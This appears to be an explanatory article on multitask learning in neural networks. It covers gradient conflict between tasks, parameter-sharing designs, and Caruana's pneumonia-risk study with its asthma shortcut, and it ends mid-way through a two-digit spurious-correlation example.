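# Multitask neural networks and shared representations: how training on several tasks helps or distorts any one goal

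## How one network learns several tasks

Multitask learning means training one neural network on several tasks at once, so that all of them use largely the same internal calculations. A task pairs one kind of input with one kind of desired output, such as a patient record with a risk ranking, or a photograph with a label for every object in it. The alternative is to train a separate network for each task. Engineers combine tasks partly to save memory and computing time, and partly because what a network learns from one task can improve its performance on another. Combining tasks can also worsen performance, because a change that helps one task also affects the others.

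In many applications, designers care about one main task and add auxiliary tasks in the hope of helping it. Ruder (2017), in *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, traces the most common multitask design to work that the computer scientist Rich Caruana published in 1993. Caruana's longer 1997 paper is still widely cited. The largest multitask networks today are language models, which translate, summarise and write code with a single set of weights.

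### Weights, losses and gradients

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, sums the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on, until the last layer produces an output. The intermediate results are called features. In an image network, one feature might be large wherever the picture contains a vertical edge. Training sets the weights and the weights determine the features, so no programmer chooses the features. When a network uses the same features for several tasks, those features form a shared representation.

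Training works by lowering a number, the loss (or objective), which measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers on the training examples. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for every weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight goes up. Training moves the weights a little way against the gradient, recomputes it, and repeats this many thousands of times:

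new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η is the step size, a small positive number. The predicted change in a loss after a small step is the dot product of the loss's gradient and the step, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. For a network with one task, the step is −η times the gradient, so the predicted change is −η times the sum of the gradient's squared entries, and the loss falls.

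### One objective for several tasks

With several tasks the weights fall into two groups. Write θ for the weights that all the tasks share and φ₁, φ₂ and so on for the weights that belong to one task each. Every task has its own loss, and training lowers a weighted sum of them:

L = α₁L₁(θ, φ₁) + α₂L₂(θ, φ₂) + … + αₘLₘ(θ, φₘ)

The task weights α set how much each task counts. In *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (2024), they are never negative and add up to 1. Designers may fix them in advance or let a rule adjust them during training. Researchers call this procedure task weighting, or scalarisation, because it turns several losses into a single number (a scalar).

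The effect on the gradients follows directly. The weights φ₁ appear in the first task's loss and nowhere else, so only the first task moves them. The shared weights θ appear in every loss, and their gradient is the weighted sum of all the tasks' gradients:

gradient on θ = α₁∇L₁ + α₂∇L₂ + … + αₘ∇Lₘ

The symbol ∇L₁ means the gradient of L₁ with respect to θ. *Leveraging convergence behavior to balance conflicting tasks in multi-task learning* (2022) describes the same division between shared and task-specific layers. More elaborate methods also commonly start from the sum. *DeepMTL2R* (2026), a software library for ranking problems such as ordering search results, contains 21 multitask algorithms, which differ in how they choose the task weights or modify the direction of the step.

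Researchers disagree about whether multitask learning is a multi-objective problem. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, treated the tasks as possibly conflicting objectives and looked for solutions that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other setting of the weights does better on one task without doing worse on another. *Multi-task problems are not multi-objective* (2021) objects that each loss concerns a separate output of the network, so an engineer could train a different network for each output and avoid any trade-off between tasks. The paper contrasts this with a model that must be accurate and also treat people of different race or gender fairly. Both requirements apply to the same output, so using separate networks would not avoid the trade-off.

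The objection is correct about the source of the conflict, but the conflict remains once designers decide to share weights. A limited set of shared weights may have no setting that is best for every task. The designers did choose this trade-off, usually for efficiency, and could have declined it. Pareto optimality is a weak guarantee for anyone with a main task. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a solution can be Pareto optimal and still be unacceptable on a critical task.

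### When two gradients disagree

Suppose a network has two shared weights. At some point in training, the main task's gradient is (2, 0), so raising the first weight increases the main loss at a rate of 2, and changing the second has no effect on it. The auxiliary task's gradient is (−1, 2), so raising the first weight decreases the auxiliary loss. Gradient descent on each task alone would therefore move the first weight in opposite directions. The dot product of the two gradients is 2 × (−1) + 0 × 2 = −2, and a negative dot product is the usual definition of gradient conflict. Many papers instead use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients. It has the same sign as the dot product and lies between −1 and 1. Here it is about −0.45.

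The main task has a weight of 1 and the auxiliary task has a weight of w. The weights need not sum to 1 because only their ratio affects the direction of the step. The combined gradient is (2 − w, 2w). With a step size of 0.01, the predicted changes in the two losses are as follows.

| Auxiliary weight w | Combined gradient | Change in main loss | Change in auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | −0.04 | +0.02 |
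| 1 | (1, 2) | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| 2 | (0, 4) | 0 | −0.08 |
| 3 | (−1, 6) | +0.02 | −0.13 |

With an auxiliary weight of 1, the main loss still falls, but at half the speed it would alone. At 2, it doesn't change. At 3, the auxiliary gradient outweighs the main gradient on the network's first weight, and the main loss rises. Conflicting gradients therefore raise the main loss only when the auxiliary weight exceeds the squared length of the main gradient divided by the size of the negative dot product, which here is 4 ÷ 2 = 2. Making the auxiliary gradient three times as long has the same effect as a task weight of 3, so a task whose loss is measured in large units can dominate training without anyone intending it.

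The arithmetic applies only to one small step. The gradients change as the weights move, so two tasks whose gradients conflict now may have aligned gradients a thousand steps later. An auxiliary task that slows the fall in the main task's training loss may also still improve final performance on new examples, which is usually the reason for adding it.

Measurements of conflict need the same caution. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) examines a system whose main task is to write reports on medical images and whose auxiliary tasks enforce clinical constraints. It reports a "negative ratio" of 53.8% between the main task and the others as confirmation of an intrinsic conflict. If this is the share of measurements with a negative cosine, it is weaker evidence than it seems, because two unrelated directions would disagree about half the time. The paper's other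 finding, that the interaction between the gradients is strongly negative in size, is better evidence of conflict. Engineers can try to reduce conflict by changing the task weights or by altering the gradients before adding them up, a distinction that *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning* (2026) draws.

### One trunk, several heads

Which weights do the tasks share? In the simplest design they share all the layers except the last one or few. The common part is the trunk, or backbone, and each task has a small output part of its own, its head. If f is the function that the trunk computes and hₖ is the head for task k, the output for that task is

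yₖ = hₖ(f(x))

Researchers call this hard parameter sharing. *Multi-Task Learning for Sparsely-Labeled Time Series* (2026) describes it as the most widespread scheme and prefers it because it uses little memory, but warns that it may be more prone to harmful interactions between tasks.

Sharing a trunk reduces the total number of weights. With five tasks, a trunk of 1,000,000 weights and heads of 10,000 weights each, five separate networks need 5 × 1,010,000 = 5,050,000 weights. One shared trunk with five heads needs 1,000,000 + 5 × 10,000 = 1,050,000, about a fifth as many. If all five tasks take the same input, the trunk also needs to run only once for each input.

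Ruder gives several reasons, most of which go back to Caruana, to expect better features from a shared trunk. Training examples contain accidental patterns, or noise, and a network that learns one task may overfit, meaning that it fits the noise and then does badly on new cases. Two tasks usually have different noise, so features that serve both are more likely to reflect something real. If data for the main task are scarce, the second task also supplies extra evidence about which parts of the input matter. Ruder also describes "eavesdropping", in which the main task's head uses a feature that the trunk learned from an auxiliary task. The feature may be hard to learn from the main task, perhaps because it affects the answer only in combination with other things, but easy to learn from an auxiliary task that depends on it more directly. In support of the general idea, Ruder cites a theoretical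 result by Jonathan Baxter that the risk of overfitting the shared weights is smaller than the risk of overfitting the heads by a factor of the order of the number of tasks.

That result concerns overfitting. A shared trunk can still have the opposite problem, in which the tasks need different features and the trunk can't provide good ones for all of them. Ma, Zhao and Hong (2018) studied this in *Modeling Task Relationships in Multi-task Learning with Multi-gate Mixture-of-Experts*. They used artificial data because researchers can't adjust how related two tasks are in real data. Each of the two tasks was to predict a number computed from the input by a formula with its own list of coefficients, and the researchers controlled the angle between the two lists. At one extreme the lists were identical and the tasks differed only in their random noise. The network was tiny, with 16 units in the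 trunk and 8 in each head, and the training settings stayed the same throughout. Averaged over 200 runs, the loss got worse as the tasks became less related.

The curves compare shared networks only with one another, so they show that relatedness matters to a shared trunk but not at what point two separate networks would have done better. Finding that point requires a single-task baseline, which is a network trained on the main task alone. Negative transfer occurs when the multitask network does worse on a task than it would have done without the others.

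### Partial sharing

With hard sharing, the designer must choose where the shared trunk ends, and the best place varies with the tasks. In *Cross-stitch Networks for Multi-task Learning*, Misra, Shrivastava and colleagues (2016) tried splitting AlexNet, a well-known image network, into two branches at every possible point. One pair of tasks was labeling each pixel by object type and estimating which way each surface faces. Both did best with a split at the fourth convolutional layer, roughly the middle of the network. In a second pair, finding objects did best with a split at the second convolutional layer, while naming the objects' attributes (whether something has wheels, for example) did best with a much later split.

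Soft parameter sharing avoids the choice. Each task keeps a complete network of its own, and the objective includes a penalty for letting the networks drift apart. For two tasks A and B with weights θ_A and θ_B it looks like this:

L = L_A(θ_A) + L_B(θ_B) + λ‖θ_A − θ_B‖²

The last term is the squared distance between the two lists of weights, and λ sets its strength. At λ = 0 the networks are independent. As λ grows, the penalty pulls their weights closer together, and in the limit the networks become identical. At values in between, a task's network can keep an unusual weight if this lowers the task's own loss by more than it adds to the penalty. The drawback is size, because five tasks again require 5,050,000 weights. Some other versions of the penalty pull every network towards the average of them all, which makes sense if the tasks are similar but makes much less sense if they form unrelated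 groups.

The cross-stitch unit, which Misra and colleagues proposed, lets training settle how much to share at each layer. It also starts with two complete networks. After certain layers it replaces each network's features with a mixture of both:

new A = α_AA × A + α_AB × B
new B = α_BA × A + α_BB × B

These α's are mixing values inside the network, not task weights. Suppose a feature has the value 2 in network A and 5 in network B, and each network keeps 0.9 of its own value and takes 0.1 of the other's. The next layer of A receives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3, and the next layer of B receives 4.7. If both cross terms are zero at every unit, the networks are separate again. The same values scale the gradients that pass back between the networks during training. Task B's gradient reaches A's features through α_BA, so a small α_BA limits both how much B can use those features and how much B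 can disturb them.

Misra and colleagues found that the mixing values changed too slowly at the usual step size, and that training worked best when their steps were 100 to 1,000 times larger. The starting values mattered little. The average error in surface direction was 34.0 degrees when each network began with a weight of 0.9 on its own features, and 34.6 degrees when that weight was 0.1.

A mixture of experts takes a different route to the same flexibility. In place of one trunk there are several smaller networks, the experts, which every task can use. Each task also has a gate, a small component that looks at the input and gives every expert a share between 0 and 1, with the shares adding up to 1. The task's head receives the experts' outputs blended in those proportions:

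yₖ = hₖ(gₖ₁(x)f₁(x) + gₖ₂(x)f₂(x) + … + gₖₙ(x)fₙ(x))

Here fᵢ is the i-th expert and gₖᵢ is the share that task k's gate gives to it. When gₖᵢ is near zero, task k barely uses expert i and sends it almost no gradient, so two conflicting tasks can come to rely on different experts without an engineer separating them. The gates add very few weights. In the artificial experiment, Ma and colleagues found that this design beat the plain shared trunk, most clearly when the tasks had little in common. They also trained it on hundreds of billions of examples from a Google recommendation system, and it outperformed the shared-trunk model then in use, both on stored data and in live tests.

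In *Beyond a Single Story*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a hotel recommender to predict a guest's overall rating and the opinions in reviews about cleanliness, rooms, location, service and other attributes. With three experts, the gate for cleanliness put 98.4% of its weight on the first expert, and the gate for rooms put 98.8% there. The gate for service put almost all its weight on the third expert, and the gate for location put 75% on the second. The gate for the overall rating spread its weight across the three at 21%, 35% and 44%. This spread is plausible because an overall rating depends on everything, but the weights are not clean evidence about the tasks. A gate responds to its input, and the rating task received data about the guest while the opinion tasks received averaged data about other guests. Performance improved as the number of experts rose from one (in effect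 an ordinary shared trunk) to three. With more than three, it fell slightly because attributes that one expert had handled together became scattered over several.

### Adapters and language models

All these designs train the tasks together. Another option is to first train a large network on a very general task and adapt it later. The standard way to adapt it is fine-tuning, which means training the network further on a smaller set of examples. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so each new task needs its own complete copy of the network.

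In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019), Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues froze the trunk and inserted small trainable modules, called adapters, between its layers. An adapter reduces a list of d features to a much shorter list of m, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d and adds it to the original features. It has 2md + d + m weights. With d = 1,000 and m = 50, that is 101,050 weights, compared with a million for an ordinary layer connecting 1,000 features to 1,000 others. At the start of training, adapters have almost no effect on the network's behavior. On nine language tests with the BERT model, which has 330 million weights, adapters scored 80.0 on average and full fine-tuning scored 80.4. Covering all nine tests took 1.3 times the original number of weights with adapters, compared with nine times for full fine-tuning.

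Because the trunk's weights are frozen, training an adapter for one task can neither harm nor help another. All the tasks benefit from what the trunk learned before it was frozen.

Language models are an extreme case of sharing, in which the tasks share nearly everything and have no heads of their own. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and uses the same output layer for every task to give a probability for each possible token. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-2, explains how this can amount to multitask learning. A network for one task estimates the probability of an output given an input. A network for many tasks must also take the task into account, and the task can be described in words as part of the input. For example, a single string can contain an instruction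 to translate into French, an English sentence and its French version, so a network has to translate to predict such strings well.

Text on the web contains many accidental examples of this kind, such as articles that quote a French phrase and then explain it in English. GPT-2 learned from about 8 million web documents, with no labels marking where one task ended and the next began. It scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage. That equalled or beat three of the four systems in the comparison, although GPT-2 had used none of the test's 127,000 training examples. In this kind of training, the mixture of texts sets the task weights implicitly, because more common kinds of text contribute more terms to the total loss and so more to the gradient.

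Sharing on this scale raises the old question of whether the tasks get in each other's way or the network is large enough for all of them. *One Model, Many Skills* (2026), on models that analyse computer code, takes the hopeful view that a large language model has room for many tasks in one set of weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models*, found some interference. They recorded which units in two language models became active on each of 15 language tasks, and most of the units active for one task were active for others too. This overlap proves little by itself, because helpful sharing would also produce it. Their comparison with single-task training is better evidence. They fine-tuned six models with LoRA, which, like adapters, freezes the original weights and trains small additions. All 15 tasks trained the same additions, so their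 gradients acted on the same weights. On a measure of how closely the answers match reference texts, every model did worse on average than when it learned each task alone. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 54.2 after the mixed training, a loss of 1.66 points. The smallest Llama model lost 0.23 points, well within the variation between runs. The interference was modest, and a modified method that keeps groups of the added weights from pulling in the same directions turned the losses into gains of 0.5 to 0.9 points.

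### Two senses of alignment with a goal

Such a comparison shows whether the extra tasks raised or lowered a score. Designers can easily read too much into the result, because "alignment with a goal" can mean either that the network scores well on the main task's training objective or that it does what its designers want, which the objective captures only approximately.

An extra task can make a network worse at its original task but better at achieving what its designers want. Ma and colleagues use the example of film recommendation. A service can easily record which films people buy and watch, and train a network to predict that, but it wants people to like the films and come back for more. A network that predicts purchases very well can still steer customers towards films with misleading trailers. Suppose the designers add a second task, predicting the rating a viewer gives afterwards,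 and use both predictions to choose what to recommend. The shared network might become slightly worse at predicting purchases while its recommendations become better for viewers. Ratings are also only an approximation of what the service wants, since many viewers never leave one.

Comparing a multitask network with a single-task baseline shows only which does better on the main objective. Both networks are trained on that objective, so the comparison can't show whether it leaves out something the designers care about. Researchers often report the average change across all tasks relative to single-task training, which can hide harm to the main task. *AutoScale* (2025), a study of how to choose task weights, uses this measure. If four auxiliary tasks improve by 2% each and the main task gets 5% worse, the average is an improvement of 0.6%, even though the main task has suffered negative transfer.

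A network that scores well can still have two further problems. It may rely on a shortcut feature, which predicts the right answer in the training data without causing it. For example, a network that recognises cows by the grass around them will do well on any test with the same kind of photographs but fail when the cows are on a beach. The network may also be misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its designers don't want, such as deceiving people or giving harmful advice. This behaviour may never come up in the main task's test questions. To find either problem, designers have to test for things the objective doesn't measure. They can change the background of the photographs, ask the model questions unrelated to its training task, or call some of the film service's customers a month later and ask whether they were glad they watched.

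## A pneumonia risk network trained to predict future lab tests

After diagnosing pneumonia, a doctor has to decide whether to admit the patient to hospital. In the 1990s the United States had about three million cases a year. About 900,000 of these patients were hospitalized, and 100,000 of those died. Many patients can recover at home, more comfortably and at lower cost, if doctors can tell in advance who is at low risk. But some of the most useful evidence comes from lab tests that hospitals usually run only after admission.

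In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) used the later lab results as auxiliary tasks. The data came from 14,199 pneumonia patients admitted to 78 hospitals in 1989. For most of them, the records held 30 basic measurements from before admission, such as age, sex and pulse, and 35 lab results from afterwards, such as blood counts and blood gases. The records also showed that 1,542 patients (10.9%) had died. The network took the early measurements as inputs and had one output for the patient's risk and extra outputs for the lab results, all fed by the same hidden layer. A doctor using the trained network would ignore the lab outputs, so a new patient would not need to have lab results yet.

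Caruana notes that other researchers with the same database had left out the lab results because they could see no use for them except as inputs. Caruana also trained networks to predict the missing results and fed those predictions to the risk network as inputs, but this helped less.

The main task was to rank patients by risk, because predicting exactly who will die is too hard and a ranking is enough to pick candidates for home care. Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell introduced a training method for this, called rankprop, in *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present*. In ordinary training the target is 0 for a patient who lived and 1 for a patient who died, so two very similar patients at middling risk can have opposite targets, and the network has to learn a needlessly jagged function to fit both. Rankprop instead sorts the training patients in each round, placing everyone who lived before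 everyone who died and ordering the patients within each group by the network's current predictions. Each patient's place in the list becomes the target for the next round.

### Deaths among the patients ranked safest

The researchers wanted methods that would also work on smaller databases, so they trained each network on only 1,000 patients. They used another 1,000 to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 12,000 or so. They repeated this ten times with different random samples. For each trained network, they took the 10% of test patients with the lowest predicted risk, then the lowest 20%, and so on up to 50%, and counted how many in each group had died.

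| | Safest 10% | Safest 20% | Safest 30% | Safest 40% | Safest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single task, ordinary 0/1 targets | 1.40% | 1.90% | 2.52% | 3.40% | 4.21% |
| Single task, rankprop | 0.83% | 1.44% | 2.10% | 2.89% | 3.86% |
| Rankprop with lab results as extra outputs | 0.74% | 1.27% | 1.97% | 2.69% | 3.64% |
| Relative change from adding the lab outputs | −10.8% | −11.8% | −6.2%* | −6.9%* | −5.7%* |

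Asterisks mark the statistically significant differences. The two largest percentages have no asterisk because so few of the safest patients died. In a test set of 12,000 patients, the tenth ranked safest includes about ten deaths with the single-task ranking and nine with the multitask ranking.

Suppose a health service ranks 10,000 patients by risk and considers the safest 3,000 for home care. With ordinary targets and no extra outputs, about 76 of the 3,000 die. Single-task rankprop lowers that to about 63, and adding the 35 lab outputs lowers it to about 59. The better objective for the main task therefore made roughly three times as much difference as the auxiliary tasks. This comparison may slightly understate the benefit of the extra tasks, because the single-task network's 32 hidden units were close to its best size, while the multitask network had 64 and would probably have done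 somewhat better with more.

Caruana also added an output trained in the ordinary way to predict death, with targets of 0 and 1. Rankprop has trouble ordering patients at such low risk that nearly all of them survive, which is where ordinary training works best. Nobody would use the new output's predictions, but training on it changed the shared layer. The death rate fell significantly among the patients ranked safest, from 0.74% to 0.66% in the safest tenth and from 1.97% to 1.88% in the safest 30%. In the safest half, it rose from 3.64% to 3.71%. That rise was not significant, but one would expect it from an extra task that is weak in that range. Whether the extra task is worth including therefore depends on how many patients the hospital plans to send home.

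### The shuffle test

Extra outputs might improve a network even when their tasks are unrelated to the main one. Gradients from unrelated tasks act as random noise on the shared weights, and a little noise during training sometimes reduces overfitting. Extra outputs also make the early layers learn faster relative to the last one. The extra tasks might also use up hidden units, leaving the main task with a smaller network that overfits less.

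Caruana tested most of these explanations at once by shuffling the auxiliary targets among the patients before training, so that one patient's record contained another patient's white cell count. The network still had the same number of outputs and each lab result kept the same spread of values, but the results were no longer related to the patient. If noise or faster learning had caused the gain, it would have survived the shuffling. Instead, the multitask network's performance fell back to about the level of the single-task one.

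The same happened on two robot-vision problems, steering along a simulated road and recognising doors. The gains were larger there, with errors on the main tasks 16% to 31% lower than for the best single-task network. But Caruana had chosen those auxiliary tasks in the hope that they would help. The pneumonia data came from people who were not thinking about multitask learning, which makes the smaller gain more convincing.

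Shuffled tasks still take up hidden units, so the test cannot rule out network size as the explanation. Caruana checked this separately by comparing the multitask networks with single-task networks of many sizes. Some of the multitask networks were larger than all the single-task networks put together, and they still did better.

The network gets no labels showing which tasks are related, so it has to learn this during training. To test whether it does, Caruana trained one network with 64 hidden units on 120 artificial functions of the form "if A is above ½, the answer is B, otherwise C", built from six variables, and measured how strongly each output depended on each hidden unit. The more variables two functions had in common, the more their outputs relied on the same hidden units, while functions with none in common tended to use different units. Lab results are messier than these functions,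 but the experiment shows that gradient descent can sort tasks by relatedness without such labels.

### Four ways an auxiliary task can help

Caruana names four mechanisms, all of which come from adding the tasks' gradients together at the shared layer.

The simplest way an extra task can help is data amplification. Suppose that two tasks depend on the same feature F, such as how badly a patient's lungs are working, and that each task's targets contain random errors. A network that learns both tasks can average over the errors. If the errors are independent and equally large, averaging halves their variance. Data amplification can also occur without noise. In *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, Caruana gives the example of one task whose answer is "A or F" and another whose answer is "not-A or F". When A is true, "A or F" is true whatever F is, so the first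 task reveals nothing about F. But in exactly those cases, "not-A or F" has the same value as F. A network trained on both tasks therefore learns something about F from every example, without needing more patients.

Attribute selection follows from this, because a clearer signal about F makes it easier to find the inputs on which F depends.

In eavesdropping, one task's head uses a feature that the trunk learned from another task. Sometimes the first task's test error rises as the network overfits, then falls again when the head begins to use that feature. An engineer who stops training at the first rise would miss the benefit. Caruana recommends training until every task seems to be overfitting and keeping a copy of the network from when the main task did best.

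The last mechanism, representation bias, affects which of several solutions training finds. Networks start from random weights, so two runs can end at different minima, which are settings of the weights where no small change lowers the loss. Caruana built a pair of tasks, P and Q. Networks trained on P alone ended at minimum A or B equally often, and networks trained on Q alone ended at A or C equally often. Networks trained on both tasks usually ended at A, the only minimum the tasks shared.

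Caruana then altered P so that networks trained on it alone always ended at B, and left Q unchanged. In joint training, P still went to B. Q could have gone to A or C equally easily, but it usually went to C. Caruana attributes this to P's gradients, which create a "tide" in the shared layer towards B and away from A. Q's own gradients don't favour A enough to counteract the tide, so Q drifts to C, which P cannot use. The networks had enough capacity for each task to settle separately, so a lack of capacity didn't force this outcome.

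The experiment shows that an auxiliary task can determine which solution the main task reaches, and can lead it away from one that the two tasks could have shared. It doesn't show a loss of accuracy, because A and C were both good minima for Q. It's also uncertain whether shared solutions are better. Caruana conjectured that features useful for several tasks tend to capture something real about the subject, but the artificial problems showed only that training favours such features.

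Representation bias can matter however much data there is, while the other mechanisms help only when the main task is short of examples. Caruana did not measure how much each contributed to the pneumonia result. One plausible reason for the gain is that death is a very coarse measure of illness. A patient who barely survived is labeled 0, the same as one who was never in danger. Caruana suggests adding length of hospital stay as an extra task to help distinguish between such patients, though some of the sickest have short stays because they die soon. Many lab results are also finely graded and may have helped in the same way.

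### How many examples an auxiliary task is worth

Caruana repeated the pneumonia experiment with kernel regression, which has no hidden layer. It predicts a patient's risk by averaging over the most similar past patients, and training decides how much each measurement counts towards similarity. Training it to predict both the lab results and the risk lowered the death rate among the 30% of patients it ranked safest from 2.85% to 2.59%. The error was lowest when each lab result counted about as much as the main task. With 100 to 800 training patients, the single-task method needed about 50% more patients to match the multitask one.

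Learning theory explains why auxiliary tasks can stand in for examples. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, derived an upper bound on excess error, which is the gap between the trained network's error on new examples and the lowest error that any network of the same design could reach. With T tasks and n examples of each, and leaving out constants and a small term for bad luck in the sample, it has roughly this form:

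excess error ≈ √(C_rep / (nT)) + √(C_head / n)

C_rep measures the complexity of the trunk, meaning how many different representations it could learn, and C_head measures the complexity of one head. All nT examples help choose the trunk, but only a task's own n examples help choose its head.

If C_rep = 10,000, C_head = 100 and n = 10,000, then with one task the trunk's term is √(10,000 / 10,000) = 1 and the head's is √(100 / 10,000) = 0.1, for a total of 1.1. The loss in this theory runs from 0 to 1, so a bound of 1.1 guarantees nothing. With 100 tasks, the trunk's term falls to √(10,000 / 1,000,000) = 0.1 and the total to 0.2. A single task would need about 302,500 examples to get the same guarantee. Adding tasks beyond 100 can lower the total by less than 0.1, because the head's term stays at 0.1.

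Baxter had reached a similar conclusion in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011, first published in 2000) by counting the examples each task needs for a fixed accuracy. That number grows like k + W/T, where k is the number of features the trunk passes to the heads, W is the number of weights in the trunk, and T is the number of tasks. With k = 100 and W = 10,000, and again ignoring constants, a single task needs 10,100 examples, while 100 tasks trained together need 200 each. The saving comes from learning the features jointly, so extra tasks save nothing if the features are already known, because W is then zero.

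Both bounds hold whether or not one representation suits all the tasks, but they are useful only if one does. Excess error is how much worse a network does than the best network with a shared trunk. If the tasks need different features, even that best network may be poor, and the bound can shrink towards zero while every task does badly. Maurer and colleagues call the existence of a good shared representation a "hope", to make clear that their mathematics does not assume it. The bound also applies to the average error over all the tasks, so it cannot guarantee an improvement on the one task that matters to a hospital.

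Caruana notes that Baxter's theory does not exactly apply to the pneumonia network, because the formula counts separate examples for each task, while the network learned to predict both risk and lab results from the same 1,000 patients. He also objects that the theory holds the size of the shared layer fixed, when in practice the best size usually grows with the number of tasks, and that it ignores how training proceeds. Stopping training at the wrong time often turns the benefit of multitask learning into a loss. And because the theory's bounds are loose, one can construct problems where adding tasks worsens performance without contradicting them.

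Maurer and colleagues also worked out when sharing features gives little benefit. For linear features and a very large number of tasks, the multitask bound is √(K/d) times the bound for separate training, where K is the number of shared features and d is the effective dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways the inputs vary. This ratio is 0.1 with 10 shared features and 1,000 dimensions, but it rises to 1 with 10 features and 10 dimensions, so there is no advantage. The pneumonia network had only 30 inputs, which may be one reason its gains were modest.

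Recent evidence from drug research, where networks are trained on many more tasks, is mixed. Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal (2026), in *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves*, trained a network with 244 heads, each predicting whether chemical compounds act on one protein. They compared it with single-task training by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The multitask network did better on 137 of the 244 tasks "at a nominally significant level", a lenient standard for so many comparisons. They also fitted curves that count an example from another task as some fraction or multiple of an example from the task itself. But the tasks that gained most were mainly those whose estimated maximum performance rose, and the gain was almost unrelated to changes in how fast the network learned a task from that task's own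 examples. Describing the benefit of a shared trunk as extra data may therefore be too simple. According to the same paper, negative transfer remains common in drug research.

### Why the networks never reached patients

The pneumonia networks belonged to a larger project of the mid-1990s, in which researchers compared several kinds of machine learning and planned a clinical trial. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that multitask networks were the project's most accurate models. On one set of patients they scored 0.86 by the same measure, AUROC, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted measurements. Their lead was about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. The researchers still judged the networks too risky and chose logistic regression.

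The warning came from a less accurate method that produces rules a person can read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. This was true in these records because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. A system that used the pattern to decide who should stay at home would deny these patients the care that had lowered their risk.

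The researchers inferred that the networks must have learned the asthma pattern, since the less accurate rule learner had, but nobody had found it inside the networks. The inference was reasonable, because logistic regression also learned the pattern, and so did a newer kind of model that Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained on the same patients two decades later.

None of those three models had lab results as extra outputs, so the auxiliary tasks cannot be blamed. The fault was in the labels of the main task. They recorded whether a patient died after receiving whatever care the hospital gave, while a doctor deciding on admission needs to know the risk without that care. Asthma was a shortcut feature: it predicted survival only as long as asthmatics went to intensive care. (Auxiliary tasks can create shortcuts of their own, but they did not create this one.)

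Treating asthma as a good sign also improved the network's score on the test patients, who had been through the same hospitals, so training for better accuracy did not discourage the pattern. The fall from 63 deaths to 59 among the patients ranked safest was a gain on the objective, but not evidence that an asthmatic sent home would be safe. Learning to predict blood gases might have given the shared layer a better feature for how ill an asthmatic patient was, but the risk output would still have learned from who survived.

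The researchers could have repaired this fault by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, removing asthma from the inputs, or changing the training data so that every asthmatic counted as a death. They worried more about faults they didn't know of. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive unusually aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned, without anyone noticing, that pregnancy lowers risk. In the logistic regression, each measurement had a single visible weight, so the researchers could correct the asthma pattern by changing one weight from negative to zero or above.

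That decision gave up some accuracy for a model that people could check, but checking reveals a problem only if someone looks at the right number and finds it odd. The newer model draws a separate curve for the effect of each measurement and adds a few terms for pairs of measurements. It scored 0.858 on these patients, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Its curves showed lower risk for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease, or a history of chest pain. Caruana, Lou and colleagues suspect that all three groups have lower risk because they get care earlier and get more of it. Researchers on the original project had not noticed the patterns for lung disease and chest pain.

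## A two-digit image experiment in which one task misleads another

In the pneumonia records, the misleading pattern about asthma came from the main task's own labels. An auxiliary task can also introduce a shortcut, by making the shared trunk compute a feature that hurts the main task. Hu and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, using images that each contain two handwritten digits, with one task per digit. The two labels are correlated in the training images, but the correlation changes in the test images.

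The paper's opening example is a network that learns to recognise both cows and types of scenery. Most photographed cows stand in pasture. The scenery task needs features for grass and open fields, so the shared trunk learns them, and the cow head receives them too. These features help predict the cow labels, so the cow head learns to treat pasture as evidence of a cow. A network trained only on cows can make the same mistake, but it would have to learn to recognise pasture without scenery labels.

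### How a feature passes between tasks

With hard sharing, the trunk has to encode whatever features any of the tasks needs, and every head has access to all of them, including those that matter only to other tasks. Training leads each head to use any feature that predicts its label, whatever the reason. When two tasks' labels are correlated, one task's features predict the other's label, so the best predictor on the training data uses them and continues to use them after the correlation changes.

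Caruana called this eavesdropping and considered it a benefit of multitask learning. Whether it helps depends on how stable the link is between the borrowed feature and the label.

Hu and colleagues state the argument formally in Proposition 1. Suppose each label has its own features and the two labels are correlated. Then the best predictor of one label gives some weight to the other label's features, even with unlimited training data. If the labels are uncorrelated, the best predictor gives those features no weight, but a predictor trained on limited data usually still gives them some, because a small sample nearly always contains some correlation by chance.

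An invented example shows the size of the effect. Each image has a left and a right digit. One task is to classify the left digit as low (0–4) or high (5–9), and the other is to do the same for the right digit. Both labels are equally common in each task, and the two digits have the same label in 80% of the training images. The right digit is always legible, but the left digit is blurred in 20% of images. When it is blurred, its shape indicates the correct label only 70% of the time.

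For a blurred left digit, the best predictor adds up the evidence as logarithms of odds:

log-odds that the left digit is high = ± log(0.7 / 0.3) ± log(0.8 / 0.2) = ± 0.85 ± 1.39

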